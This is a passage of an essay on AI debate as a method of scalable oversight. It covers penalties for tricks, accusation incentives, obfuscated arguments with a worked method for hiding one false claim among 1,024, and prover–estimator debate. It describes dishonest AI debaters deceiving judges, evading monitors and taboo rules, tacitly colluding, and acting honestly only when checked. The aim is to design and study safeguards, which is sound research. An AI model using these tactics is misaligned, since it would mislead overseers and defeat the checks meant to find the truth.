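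Nobody seems to have measured how often judges would uphold false accusations. There is some reason to worry, because in the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues, about half of the judges who had read a plain debate still reported some bias. Reporting bias in a questionnaire is easier than ruling that a particular passage used a trick after hearing a defence, so the rate of upheld false accusations should be lower, but it would have to be much lower to fall under 25%.

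*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes a harsher scheme. Whenever the judge thinks a debater has decisively refuted the opponent's last statement, the debater gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. An accuser therefore risks losing 2 points later to gain 1 now, so an accusation is worthwhile only if it's more than twice as likely to succeed as to be refuted. A true accusation with a 70% chance of success and a 20% chance of later refutation gains 0.3 points on average. If a clever dishonest debater can raise the chance of refutation to 40%, the same accusation loses 0.1 points on average, and the honest debater should leave the trick unchallenged.

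This scheme assumes that every bad argument, including every bad accusation, has an explanation of why it is bad. The essay calls such an explanation a defeater and the assumption "defeaters have defeaters". The assumption is plausible, but it doesn't rule out fake defeaters that convince the judge just as well. After a discussion with a commenter, the essay's author added a note conceding that the assumption gives little reason to prefer these payoffs to ordinary ones. If a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply, the judge cannot tell honest play from dishonest play under any scoring rule.

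### Accusation as a trick

An accusation can help a debater even when the judge rejects it, because a judge who has just spent several minutes considering whether one side is manipulative may read that side's next argument with suspicion. If this suspicion is worth 0.02 points to a failed accuser, a challenge with a 0.05 fee becomes worth making at about a 17% chance of success instead of 25%. False accusations would then benefit the accuser on average even if the judge upheld only 20% of them.

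Krabbe saw a similar difficulty in ordinary discussion. He thought people should have the right to question whether any move is correct, but also need some defence against nit-picking and completely unwarranted charges. He called balancing the two the equity problem. A fee is one attempt at a balance, since it leaves every passage open to challenge but discourages frivolous challenges. Another is to have a second judge hear the challenge and show it to the main judge only if it succeeds.

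American high-school debate has tried stricter rules. In the early 2020s, the National Speech & Debate Association, which sets the rules for many tournaments, let debaters formally accuse an opponent of inventing or distorting evidence. The judge then stopped the round and examined the source. If the judge agreed, the accused lost the round; otherwise, the accuser did.

The effect of such high stakes depends on who is winning. A debater that stakes everything on an accusation gains whenever the accusation is more likely to succeed than the debater is to win normally. A debater with a 10% chance of winning should make an accusation that has a 15% chance of success, while one with a 90% chance should keep quiet about a violation that it could prove 85% of the time. Barnes and colleagues noticed that their own rules gave a debater with a 10% chance of winning a reason to raise any objection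 more likely to succeed than that. Unlike accusations of fearmongering, which have no source to check, formal evidence challenges probably avoid the worst of this problem, because a judge can check a quotation against its source and few false accusations will succeed.

Competitive debaters also make informal accusations, known as "theory" arguments. A debater proposes a rule of fair play, says the opponent broke it, explains why this made the debate unfair and asks the judge to decide the round on that basis. The opponent can dispute the rule, the violation or the remedy. A theory argument closely resembles a dubious-strategy challenge, and it needs no list of banned tactics.

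In the comments on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, Elasky writes that policy debate and Lincoln–Douglas, a one-against-one format, "have degenerated to argumentative games". Almost the only fixed rules left are the two sides, the speaking times and the announced topic, and debaters often don't even discuss the topic. He blames intense competition in general and doesn't single out theory arguments. But arguing about fairness is an obvious way to win without discussing the topic, and an AI debater in training would be under much more pressure to win than a teenager.

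David Africa, a former champion in other formats who commented on the same post, gives a smaller example of this. Debaters learn to use phrases such as "structural reasons", often incorrectly, because judges reward them, and he saw something similar in a few of his own AI experiments. If judges often upheld challenges that mentioned "manipulative framing", debaters would soon make that accusation everywhere. Trainers could test for this by giving the judge some debates with known tricks and some without, and checking whether the wording of an accusation predicts the ruling better than the challenged passage does.

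### Challenges to challenges, and lost time

A debater accused of using a trick can reply that the accusation is itself a trick. Sometimes this will be true, so a rule against counter-accusations would leave honest debaters exposed to false accusations. But without a limit, the debaters could accuse each other indefinitely.

The OpenAI rules set a fixed depth, and the judge must decide the debate at that point. A debater who knows the limit can save its worst accusation for the last level, where nobody can challenge it. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the debate stops at random, so no debater knows which statement will be the last. Fees that increase with depth would also work. If the fee is 0.05 for a challenge, 0.10 for a challenge to that challenge and 0.20 for the next, nobody would go beyond the second level for a reward of 0.20, since even a certain victory would only return the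 fee.

Even a short dispute takes time from the original question. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. If a challenge takes three minutes to read and decide, three challenges leave one minute for the original question about the bridge. They also worried that a dishonest debater might delay or confuse a debate to force a draw, which is a good result for someone defending a wrong answer. Sending challenges to a second judge would protect the main judge's ten minutes, but the trainers would need the second judge's time as well.

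*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* quotes an argument by Vojtech Kovarik suggesting that trying to discourage these disputes by penalising both debaters when a dispute ends in confusion would backfire. Suppose a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise its chance of winning by 5% but would have a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater should point out the flaw if confusion leads to a draw, but if confusion means that both sides lose, it should say nothing, and the judge never hears about the flaw.

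### A judge who has already been fooled

A judge frightened by the story of the schoolchildren may well think it was a fair warning, and would have to admit to having fallen for it in order to call it a trick.

An accusation makes the judge's task easier by pointing to one passage and one suspected trick, whereas the judges in the detective-story experiment had to search a whole debate unaided. Barnes and colleagues thought that detecting evidence of a lie could be much easier than weighing two whole arguments, and they told judges that a debater caught lying or misleading should lose. But nobody has tested whether pointing out a suspected trick is enough to undo the impression the passage has already made.

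A new judge would avoid part of the problem, because they would read the accusation before the passage and have no earlier verdict to defend. They would still need some facts from the main debate, such as what the debaters had already said about the beams, and the dishonest debater would try to include frightening ones. A neutral summary might help, if trainers could find someone with no stake in the result to write it.

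A new judge doesn't help when the accuser can't explain what is wrong. In the discussion of Barnes and Christiano's post, a reader suggested that an honest debater facing a suspicious argument should start a debate about whether it was suspicious. Someone replied that this was the obvious next step, but that an expert's reasons may be hard to justify to a judge. Someone who has solved many physics problems may just feel that a certain approach will make things messy. That feeling might be right nearly every time, but a judge who hasn't solved those problems has only the debater's word for it. If the judge would uphold such an accusation less than a quarter of the time, the honest debater should save its 0.05 points and answer the argument instead.

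## What a proven trick should cost the debater

If the honest debater challenges the passage about the schoolchildren and the judge agrees that it was a trick, the trainers still have to decide how heavily to penalize the dishonest debater. They face the same decision when software finds a breach of a taboo rule or an auditor confirms a monitor's flag. A mild penalty may leave the trick worth trying, but a severe penalty given to an honest debater by mistake makes the false answer win.

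### Four penalties

The effect of a penalty depends on the debate's scoring rule. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes debaters that learn from the judge's confidence. If the judge is 75% sure of one answer, the debater arguing for it gets a small positive reward and the opponent gets a small negative one. A simple formula for this reward is 2p − 1, where p is the judge's confidence in a debater's answer. In this example the scores are 0.5 and −0.5, and the two scores always add up to zero.

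| Penalty | Who wins | Do the scores still add up to zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the passage | Whoever the judge favors on the rest of the debate | Yes |
| Deduct points | Whoever has the higher score after the deduction | Only if the opponent receives the points |
| Automatic loss | The opponent, whichever answer it defends | Yes |
| Separate training penalty | Whoever the judge favors | Only if the opponent receives an equal bonus |

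American policy debate enforces its ban on late arguments with the mildest penalty. According to *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, judges know to ignore new topics in the final speech. This penalty is weak because a debater has little to lose by breaking the rule. Suppose a frightening passage raises the judge's confidence in the wrong answer from 40% to 50%, but the judge recognises and disregards the trick 60% of the time. The average confidence is then 44%, so the trick still helps the dishonest debater. Using the space for ordinary evidence worth 3 percentage points would be better only if the judge recognised and disregarded the trick more than 70% of the time.

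Deducting points as well can remove the remaining gain. The extra 4 percentage points of confidence are worth 0.08 points, so a deduction of more than about 0.13, imposed 60% of the time, makes the trick lose points on average. If the judge can't disregard the passage, the trick is worth 0.2 points and the deduction has to exceed 0.33.

Where the deducted points go affects whether debaters expose each other's tricks. Irving and colleagues noted that debaters might remember earlier debates, but argued that this wouldn't change the best strategy because the game is zero-sum. If deducted points disappear, the game is no longer zero-sum and that argument fails. Two debaters would both keep more points by staying quiet about each other's tricks than by exposing them, so debaters that remember earlier debates could learn to tolerate the tricks. Giving the points to the opponent removes this shared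 interest, but it also increases the reward for a false accusation.

A separate training penalty of 0.3 discourages a trick as much as deducting 0.3 from the judge's score, because training responds to the total reward. But with a separate penalty, the verdict reflects only the judge's opinion of the answers, not a punishment for misconduct. This matters because trainers may also use verdicts to teach a model to imitate the judge, or to decide which answer to accept. Trainers can also impose a separate penalty after an audit, or on both debaters in the same debate. The drawback is that a debater that wins with a trick is still recorded as the winner.

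A scoring formula can discourage risky lies without anyone ruling on them. Michael and colleagues gave each debater a score of log₂(p), where p is the judge's confidence in that debater's answer. These scores aren't zero-sum. Suppose a lie would raise the judge's confidence from 50% to 95% if the judge believed it, but lower it to 5% if the opponent exposed it. The liar would gain 0.93 points if believed and lose 3.32 if exposed, so the lie is worthwhile only if it has at least a 78% chance of success. With a score of 2p − 1, it would need only a 50% chance. But an honest debater faces the same steep loss if the judge wrongly decides that it lied, so it might leave out a true claim that sounds suspicious.

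### The case for automatic loss

In competitive human debate, a debater is penalized for leaving any of the opponent's arguments unanswered, so making a lot of arguments is a good tactic. Irving and colleagues held that in AI debate, by contrast, pointing out a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments should be enough to win, because a short debate can stand in for a huge tree of arguments only if the line the debaters follow settles the whole question.

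A rule that refuting one claim wins the debate would help an honest debater who faces 37 claims under a word limit. Otherwise, refuting a claim still leaves 36. Under the rule, the honest debater can choose the weakest claim, and every extra claim gives the opponent another way to lose.

Irving and colleagues expected some judges to find automatic loss unintuitive. A judge may be tempted to keep believing a debater's emotionally convincing point even after the opponent shows that the debater's other, less convincing point was misleading. In the footbridge debate, the dishonest debater might bring up the schoolchildren and then falsely claim that the bolts are the wrong grade. The honest debater could disprove the claim with the supplier's certificate, but the judge would still be picturing the children. Under automatic loss, the dishonest debater loses because of the false claim about the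 bolts, so the honest debater doesn't have to overcome the judge's fear.

Irving and colleagues made an exception for arguments that combine several pieces of weak evidence. Suppose an honest debater offers five independent findings and is 80% sure of each. There is a 67% chance that at least one is wrong, so the debater would usually lose under a rule that a single false claim loses the debate. They suggested requiring debaters to state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated their confidence in it.

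Barnes and colleagues gave judges another reason to rule against a debater that misleads. In their 2020 rules, they told the judge to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. If one debater has clearly misled the judge, the other must be the honest one. The judge can also accept anything both debaters agree on.

They knew that both debaters might be lying, but argued that this wouldn't change the best strategy. If honesty beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time under these rules, an ideal player will be honest, however the judge decides debates between two liars.

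### Debaters that are not yet honest

Early in training, both debaters will often lie, so catching one of them is little evidence about which answer is right. Barnes and colleagues worried that their rules might reward complete honesty without reliably rewarding a debater for becoming less dishonest. Training works by small improvements, so a debater might then never reach an honest strategy that wins.

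A reader of their post thought that automatic loss might supply the missing reward, because the judge will usually catch the more blatant liar first. Suppose that in each round the judge has a 20% chance of catching one debater and a 10% chance of catching the other, and that the debate continues if the judge catches both. The less dishonest debater will then win about 69% of the debates that end with one debater caught. The reader added that much depends on whether judges reward pedantry, since a debater cornered on one point will start arguing, sometimes correctly, that the point is irrelevant.

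Automatic loss can also reward a debater for saying very little. If an honest debater sets out a ten-step calculation of the bridge's strength, its opponent can look for a mistake in every step, but an opponent that merely calls the bridge unsafe gives the honest debater almost nothing to attack. The judge therefore also needs an instruction to rule against a debater that neither supports its own answer nor challenges the other side's reasons.

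Some faults are too common among honest debaters to justify an automatic loss. Barnes and colleagues rejected that penalty for ambiguous wording because the honest debater "will inevitably say ambiguous things too". Appeals to fear raise the same problem, as the warning about carbon monoxide shows.

### Why Michael and colleagues dropped the rule

Michael and colleagues decided not to tell judges to give exposed lies the maximum penalty, because even a skilled, honest human debater could misread a story, and the judge couldn't always tell whether a debater had lied. They also wanted to see what norms the participants would develop on their own. They asked judges only for the probability that each answer was the one the question's writer had marked as correct.

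Judges usually ruled strongly against a debater caught in an obvious lie, which sometimes led them to the wrong answer. In some debates the honest debater had made a mistake about the story, and in others the dishonest debater persuaded the judge that the honest one had lied. At least one honest debater lied deliberately, thinking it would help.

An exposed falsehood by the honest debater contributed to 8% of the wrong verdicts in 154 human debates, or about two of roughly 24. The honest side lost those debates without an automatic-loss rule, so the figure doesn't measure how much harm the rule would have done. The rule would have done harm where a judge forgave an honest debater's mistake and chose the right answer, and Michael and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

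They expected a norm of punishing exposed lies to become more useful as debaters improve. They also suggested experiments in which the judge can announce such a norm during the debate, for instance by warning both sides that any lie or mistake will get the maximum penalty. Researchers could then compare the accuracy of different norms.

### When forfeits help

Suppose the honest debater wins a fraction w of debates without the rule. The rule makes the dishonest debater forfeit with probability d and the honest one with probability h, but never both in the same debate. For now, assume that forfeits are independent of who would otherwise have won.

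The honest debater now wins whenever the rule strikes its opponent, and wins its usual share of the debates in which the rule strikes nobody:

new share = d + (1 − d − h)w

Subtracting w gives the change:

d(1 − w) − hw

The rule corrects a wrong verdict when it makes a dishonest debater lose a debate they would have won, which happens with probability d(1 − w). It makes a correct verdict wrong when it does the same to an honest debater, which happens with probability hw. The rule therefore helps only if d/h is greater than w/(1 − w).

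If w is 0.70 and d is 0.20, the honest debater's share rises to 72.5% when h is 0.05 but falls to 69% when h is 0.10. The break-even value of h is about 0.086. A rule can therefore penalize the dishonest debater twice as often as the honest one and still lower the honest debater's share.

| Honest debater's share without the rule | Strikes on dishonest debaters needed for each strike on an honest one |
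|---|---|
| 50% | More than 1 |
| 60% | More than 1.5 |
| 70% | More than 2.3 |
| 80% | More than 4 |
| 84% | More than 5.25 |
| 90% | More than 9 |

The condition is equivalent to d/(d + h) > w, which means that the debater who forfeits under the rule must be the dishonest one more often than the judge is right. A forfeit replaces the judge's opinion with a finding of misconduct, so it's useful only if the finding is a better guide to the answer. As judges become more accurate, d/h has to rise. It must exceed 5.25 at the 84% accuracy that Michael and colleagues' judges reached, and 9 at the 90% that Barnes and colleagues wanted.

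A typical monitor's flags would be far too unreliable to justify automatic loss. The hypothetical monitor described earlier flagged 15.6% of dishonest debaters' arguments and 11.4% of honest debaters'. Suppose each side makes one argument per debate, the flags are independent, and flags on both sides cancel out. Automatic loss would then go to the dishonest debater in 13.8% of debates and the honest one in 9.6%, a ratio of about 1.4. The rule would help only if honest debaters were winning fewer than 59% of debates without it. It is much easier to defend for a fabricated quotation, where false alarms should be very rare.

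Ignoring the offending passage is a milder penalty than automatic loss, and it works better when mistakes are common. Suppose that ignoring a passage raises the honest debater's chance of winning by 10 percentage points if the opponent wrote it, and lowers it by 10 points if the honest debater did. With w at 0.70, d at 0.20 and h at 0.10, ignoring passages raises the honest debater's win rate to 71%, while automatic loss lowers it to 69%. If h falls to 0.05, automatic loss works better, with a win rate of 72.5% compared with 71.5% for ignoring passages.

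### Which verdicts the strikes change

Strikes are probably correlated with who would have won. Striking a dishonest debater that was going to lose doesn't change the result, so the rule does more good if its strikes fall mainly in debates the dishonest side would have won.

Let a be the share of strikes on dishonest debaters that fall in debates they would have won, and let b be the same share for honest debaters. The change in the honest debater's share is da − hb. Under independence, a = 1 − w and b = w, which gives the earlier formula. With w at 0.70, d at 0.20 and h at 0.10, a is 0.3 and the rule lowers the honest debater's share by one point. If a were 0.8 and b stayed at 0.7, the rule would raise the share by nine points, to 79%, with the same number of strikes.

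There is good reason to expect a to be high. The dishonest side can win a debate because of a trick, so without a penalty it may often win the debates in which it uses a detectable trick.

But if the judge of the debate also decides whether a passage was a trick, *a* could be low. A judge fooled by the trick may not condemn it, and one who sees through it would probably have ruled for the honest debater anyway. If *a* were only 0.1 and *b* stayed at 0.7, the honest debater's share would fall to 65%. In practice *b* might fall too, because judges would mostly strike honest debaters they already disbelieved, and the rule would then change few verdicts in either direction. Sending challenges to a second judge should raise *a*.

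These formulas also hold the debaters' behaviour fixed, but the threat of losing might stop them using tricks. Suppose it raises w from 0.70 to 0.80 and leaves d and h at 0.05 each. The honest debater then wins 77% of debates. The remaining strikes hit both debaters equally often, so the rule fails the break-even test, which requires d/h to be above 4. Yet abolishing the rule could bring the tricks back and return the honest debater's win rate to 70%.

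Trainers can't assume this deterrence will work. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) studied games in which one AI system argues for a claim and another estimates the probability that its parts are true. In theory, these games have equilibria with good incentives, but the trained agents often didn't reach them. They learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into play that conveyed no useful information.

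## Dishonest arguments that look like honest ones

Penalizing proven tricks doesn't deter a debater from using a trick that nobody can prove. Barnes and her colleagues at OpenAI encountered such tricks in 2019 and 2020, when people played the debaters in debates about physics. The arguments that troubled them most were calm and relevant, so they would have broken no taboo rule and given a monitor little reason to flag them.

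### Physics debates at OpenAI

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that take careful thought but little mathematics. In one, a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts, and the reader has to work out whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same. Barnes and colleagues wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right.

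At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters, and workers recruited online, many of whom rushed, judged the results. But even very smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate didn't reliably find the right answer. The group then stopped looking for small statistical improvements and adopted its target of more than 90% correct verdicts, reasoning that if honesty has a systematic advantage, judges should almost always be right. It published no overall accuracy figure, so these debates show which tactics worked on judges but not how often.

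One tactic was to evade questions. In a debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice were denser in some places than in others. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a different question. Judges struggled to keep track of which questions each side had answered. Another tactic was to control the framing by dividing a problem in the unhelpful way described earlier.

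The group responded with the structured rules described earlier, which focus each round on one disputed claim. These rules made questions harder to dodge. But they also made it easier to exploit an ambiguous word, because a debater now had 250 characters for a claim and everything supporting it, and the judge looked mainly at one small part of the argument.

### An iceberg with two meanings

In one problem, an iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over.

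Made-up numbers show the mistake. Suppose the iceberg contains 9 kg of ice, with a volume of about 10 litres. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, so the iceberg displaces 9 litres both before and after the air escapes. Before, those 9 litres might consist of 6 litres of submerged ice and 3 litres of submerged air. Afterwards, they are all submerged ice. The ice displaces 3 litres more than it did, but the total is unchanged, so no water spills.

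The claim that the iceberg's displacement increases is true only if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, while the claim that this makes the water spill over works only if the term includes the air. No single meaning supports the whole argument, but when the opponent attacks either claim, the debater can defend it by choosing the meaning that fits. Barnes agreed with Filan that this closely resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under attack.

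The honest debater can point out the switch, but only in very little space and to a judge who sees only half of the argument. Barnes and colleagues found that this didn't work reliably, and they expected the problem to get much worse with concepts less familiar than volume.

A ban on ambiguous terms would rule out both the dishonest argument and the correct reply. "The iceberg's displacement stays the same" is true of the ice and air together and false of the ice alone. The honest debater could specify "ice and air", but other ambiguities would remain. "Displacement" could also include the air that the iceberg pushes aside, and "weight" could mean either the force of gravity on the iceberg or that force minus the small buoyant force from the surrounding air. A debater can't settle every such question in 250 characters. A monitor that checked one claim at a time would do no better, since each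 claim is reasonable on some reading.

### Making a debater commit

Cross-examination works better here than a ban. The honest debater asks a saved copy of the opponent whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air, and only then decides which claim to attack. Because the copy answers before that decision, it can't choose the meaning that best defends the attacked claim.

If the copy answers that the phrase means only the ice, the honest debater accepts that this displacement increases and disputes the inference from that increase to a spill. If the copy answers that the phrase includes the air, the honest debater disputes the claim that displacement increases. A copy that answers at random will soon contradict itself, since five coin-toss answers would include both meanings 94% of the time. If the copy refuses to answer, the honest debater can show the judge the refusal when the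 opponent next relies on the phrase.

In the complexity-theory version of debate, cross-examination extends the problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs may be exponentially long. Like the original PSPACE theorem, this result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) describes a protocol that restores a model's saved state before every question. The protocol counts no overhead for this step, but with a real model each restoration means copying the state.

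Committing to a meaning exposes an error only if the honest debater knows where to look. Barnes found a case where she didn't know where to look while playing both sides of a debate about whether water squirts equally far from two pipes. She knew that without friction it had to, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual-motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and so should squirt water further. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the faulty step.

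She might still have won by appealing to perpetual motion, but the judge would have had to weigh two whole arguments about physics. The group wanted debates to end in one small claim that a judge could check.

### One false claim in 1,024

The Bernoulli case is an obfuscated argument because both debaters can know the conclusion is wrong without being able to find the error. Barnes and Christiano give a method in formal logic for constructing such an argument for any false claim.

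Call the false claim F. The dishonest debater picks some other claim, A, that both debaters think is 50% likely to be true, and defends F with two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

In formal logic, "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, exactly one of the two claims is false. If A is true, it is claim 2 ("if A, then F"), and if A is false, it is claim 1 ("A"). An honest debater who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which claim to attack.

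Suppose it attacks claim 1. The dishonest debater picks another claim, B, that also seems 50% likely, and defends A by saying "if B, then A" and "if 'if B, then A' is true, then A is true". The truth of these two claims depends on A and B:

| A | B | "If B, then A" | "If 'if B, then A' is true, then A is true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True or false | True | True |
| False | True | False | True |
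| False | False | True | False |

A true claim therefore splits into two true claims, and a false claim splits into one true claim and one false one. The debater can defend claim 2 in the same way. After two rounds of splitting, there are four claims. Exactly one is false, and it is equally likely to be any of the four. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false.

A debate follows a single branch, so the honest debater would have to guess the right half ten times in a row, and would reach the false claim about once in a thousand debates. A judge who checked 100 claims at random would have a 10% chance of finding the false one, and would need to check 922 for a 90% chance. If there were time for that many checks, the debaters could write out their whole arguments for someone to check, and the debate would save no time.

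Barnes and Christiano describe an equivalent of nested conditionals for arguments in ordinary language, such as those about physics. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. The claim should also sound like something an honest debater would say. After many repetitions, the debater has either reached a true claim or collected enough false assumptions to defend almost anything. Barnes and Christiano's group wrote such arguments for problems about the iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string.

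### Looking for a distinguishing mark

Some obfuscated arguments are easy to recognise. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes, which nobody is known to have found. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime. A dishonest debater can still argue that it is prime by choosing a number X and claiming that RSA-2048 has no prime factors below X and none above X. One of these claims is false, but an honest debater who could reliably say which one could also factor RSA-2048.

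The dishonest debater can also copy the honest side's complaint and say there must be an error somewhere in the proof that the quick test works. But Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could tell these two situations apart. Finding a mistake in the proof should be much easier than factoring the number, so failing to find a mistake is good evidence for the proof, while failing to find a factor is very weak evidence that none exists. They thought it should be possible to "identify and taboo dishonest arguments of this flavor". For example, a rule might forbid a debater from supporting an answer by dividing up a search that neither side can carry out.

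The group could find no feature that set the dishonest physics arguments apart from honest ones. The dishonest arguments are long and a single false step ruins them, but the same is true of many honest arguments. The group wrote honest arguments for some of the same kinds of problem. Each had about 30 claims with less than half of it written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim at the end of a branch to side with the honest debater. If a judge is 99% sure of each of 60 steps, and mistakes in them are independent, the whole argument has only a 55% chance of being sound.

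An obfuscated argument also differs from the reasoning that led the debater to its belief. But an expert who reaches an answer through intuition and shortcuts has to make a different, longer argument to a layperson. A taboo rule or monitor that flagged either feature would often wrongly flag honest debaters explaining difficult subjects.

There is little evidence that debaters can produce obfuscated arguments at will. Barnes told Filan that the group "haven't robustly experimentally shown" this. They had written several, reviewed them and concluded that someone who practised would get good at it. She said she might notice something odd about an obfuscated argument in mechanics, where arguments from energy tend to be simpler than arguments from forces, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like. When a reader asked whether the group had given the arguments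 to other experts to find the flaws, Barnes replied that they hadn't done so systematically.

### Challenging the whole argument

The same reader made the proposal discussed earlier, that the honest debater should start a debate about whether the argument is suspicious. Barnes agreed with the idea but doubted that an expert could justify the suspicion to the judge. She thought debate was probably poorly suited to knowledge drawn from patterns in many past cases, the kind of knowledge that often leads experts to distrust an approach.

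The dishonest debater can also claim that a long honest argument contains an error they can't locate. The judge then hears the same accusation from both sides. A penalty for making accusations wouldn't help a judge who can't tell which one is true.

A track record might partly replace the missing explanation. If a debater's suspicions had been right 95% of the time on problems with known answers, the judge would have some reason to trust them on a new problem. But the debater might learn to report its suspicions honestly only when trainers could check them, and to accuse its opponent whenever it was losing and they couldn't.

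Another reader suggested that both debaters write out detailed arguments in advance and quote from each other's during the debate. If a passage lacked support, the opponent could demand the supporting sentences. The reply was that this would work only for arguments short enough to write out in full, and the group had hoped debate could settle questions whose complete arguments were far longer.

### Prover–estimator debate

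Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a game in which the opponent no longer has to find the error. The two sides have different jobs:

1. The prover, Alice, answers the question and supports her answer with a few subclaims.
2. The estimator, Bob, gives probabilities for the subclaims. He can also say how they depend on one another, for example that exactly one of them is false.
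3. Alice chooses a subclaim to examine next and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a human can judge.

Alice gains points if Bob's probability is wrong in the direction she named, and loses points if it is wrong in the other direction. The number of points depends on the size of his error, and Bob's score is the negative of Alice's. Until the last round, the check is whether Bob's new probabilities fit his earlier ones, and in the last round the check is human judgment. Alice also starts with a small reward that depends on how well her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate.

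To see how this deals with obfuscation, suppose that one of Alice's four subclaims is false and neither side knows which. Bob gives each a 75% chance of being true. If Alice says that 75% is too low for one of them, she gains 0.25 points if the subclaim is true and loses 0.75 if it is false. On average she gets 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0, and she does no better by saying that 75% is too high, so she can't gain from an error that she can't find.

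Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can generally keep Alice's gains from such choices close to zero, on average over many questions, using a comparable amount of computation to hers. But their bound on his work rises more than eightfold for each subclaim added to a round, so rounds have to stay small. Bob must also know what Alice knows. Irving said in a discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), his and Brown-Cohen's summary of the work, that the result wouldn't hold if Alice were a much stronger model.

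### Honest arguments that the estimator can defeat

Bob can use the same method against a true argument. Suppose Alice honestly gives 100 correct steps, all of which her conclusion depends on, and Bob says that exactly one is wrong but he doesn't know which. His probability for each step is then 99%, only one percentage point too low, yet he has rejected her conclusion completely. Alice can correct him on any step, but she gains very little from each correction.

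Brown-Cohen and colleagues can guarantee that an honest prover wins only by assuming that her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of error, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance, where ρ is a fairly small number. The 100-step argument has a ρ of 100. Their example of a more stable argument concerns a drug that two-thirds of studies have found effective. To overturn that majority, Bob would have to cast doubt on a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones. If he doesn't say which ones, his probability for each favourable study must be 25 percentage points too low, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

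Even a stable argument might give trainers a weak signal. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument. If ρ is 4 and d is 5, that minimum is 1/4,096 of a point, while the reward from the last round alone can be nearly a whole point.

If Alice can't find a stable argument for a true answer, she loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish unstable arguments for true answers from those for false answers, and rejecting both is safer than accepting both. A trainer worried about obfuscated arguments no longer has false answers winning this way, but now has true answers losing because nobody can defend them.

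Their first published proof was mistaken. It defined stability using the conditional probability of one subclaim given the truth of others. Chen, Li and Xun found the error, and the corrected version uses the overall probability of each subclaim. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper that builds on the protocol, likewise describes it as avoiding obfuscated arguments only for problems that can be broken down in a sufficiently stable way.

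In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's mind about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She thought the protocol did not solve the examples in the 2020 post. She had always seen the difficulty as telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones, because one can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She hoped instead for a protocol for recognising when the debaters understood an argument well enough to find a flaw if there was one.

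She had also become less sure that the problem would often arise. She thought it plausible that, given fairly weak assumptions about what the debaters know, the 2020 method wouldn't work for every false claim. The honest debaters in her experiments might also have used the wrong tactics, and perhaps could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving had shown that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth. But the judge has to know that the evidence is independent. If three engineers all relied on the same faulty measurement of the footbridge, their opinions would look like three separate pieces of evidence.

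Prover–estimator debate also doesn't prevent ordinary tricks. In the same discussion, Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people systematically rated claims with negative sentiment as improbable. Alice writes the subclaims and chooses which to pursue, so she could steer the debate towards wording that humans misjudge. Irving acknowledged that systematic human bias could break the method, though he thought other protocols might resist some kinds of bias.

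The agents in Guan and Hou's training experiment failed to learn good play, but the experiment did not test obfuscation, since the debates were shallow and included no arguments with deliberately hidden errors. The models had 1 to 8 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and answered questions about long passages. The prover's subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support. In a sample debate, the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50% even though it could read the passage. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, and they don't think size alone explains the failure. They recommend getting the estimator to give reliable probabilities before testing it against an obfuscating prover.

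## What happens when debaters are trained under these safeguards

In the detective-story experiment, debaters used jargon and bad reasoning because the researchers told them to, so a safeguard that caught those tricks once would keep catching them. A debater in training, however, produces many arguments and becomes more likely to write ones like those the judge's verdicts rewarded. If a safeguard blocks 90% of a debater's tricks, only the other 10% still win, so the debater will use them more as training continues.

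### One round against a ban, and one against a monitor

Suppose the footbridge debate has a rule against vivid descriptions of death. Early in training, the dishonest debater sometimes breaks it by writing about the schoolchildren, and loses points each time. About 3% of its arguments say that no responsible council gambles with lives, which the rule allows. If arguments with this remark win more often than the debater's other arguments, each round of training makes the remark more common. If every round raised its odds of appearing by 20%, it would be in 54% of the debater's arguments after 20 rounds. The debater wouldn't need to understand the rule or intend to get around it. A trainer who counted only violations would think the ban had worked, because the vivid descriptions would have disappeared.

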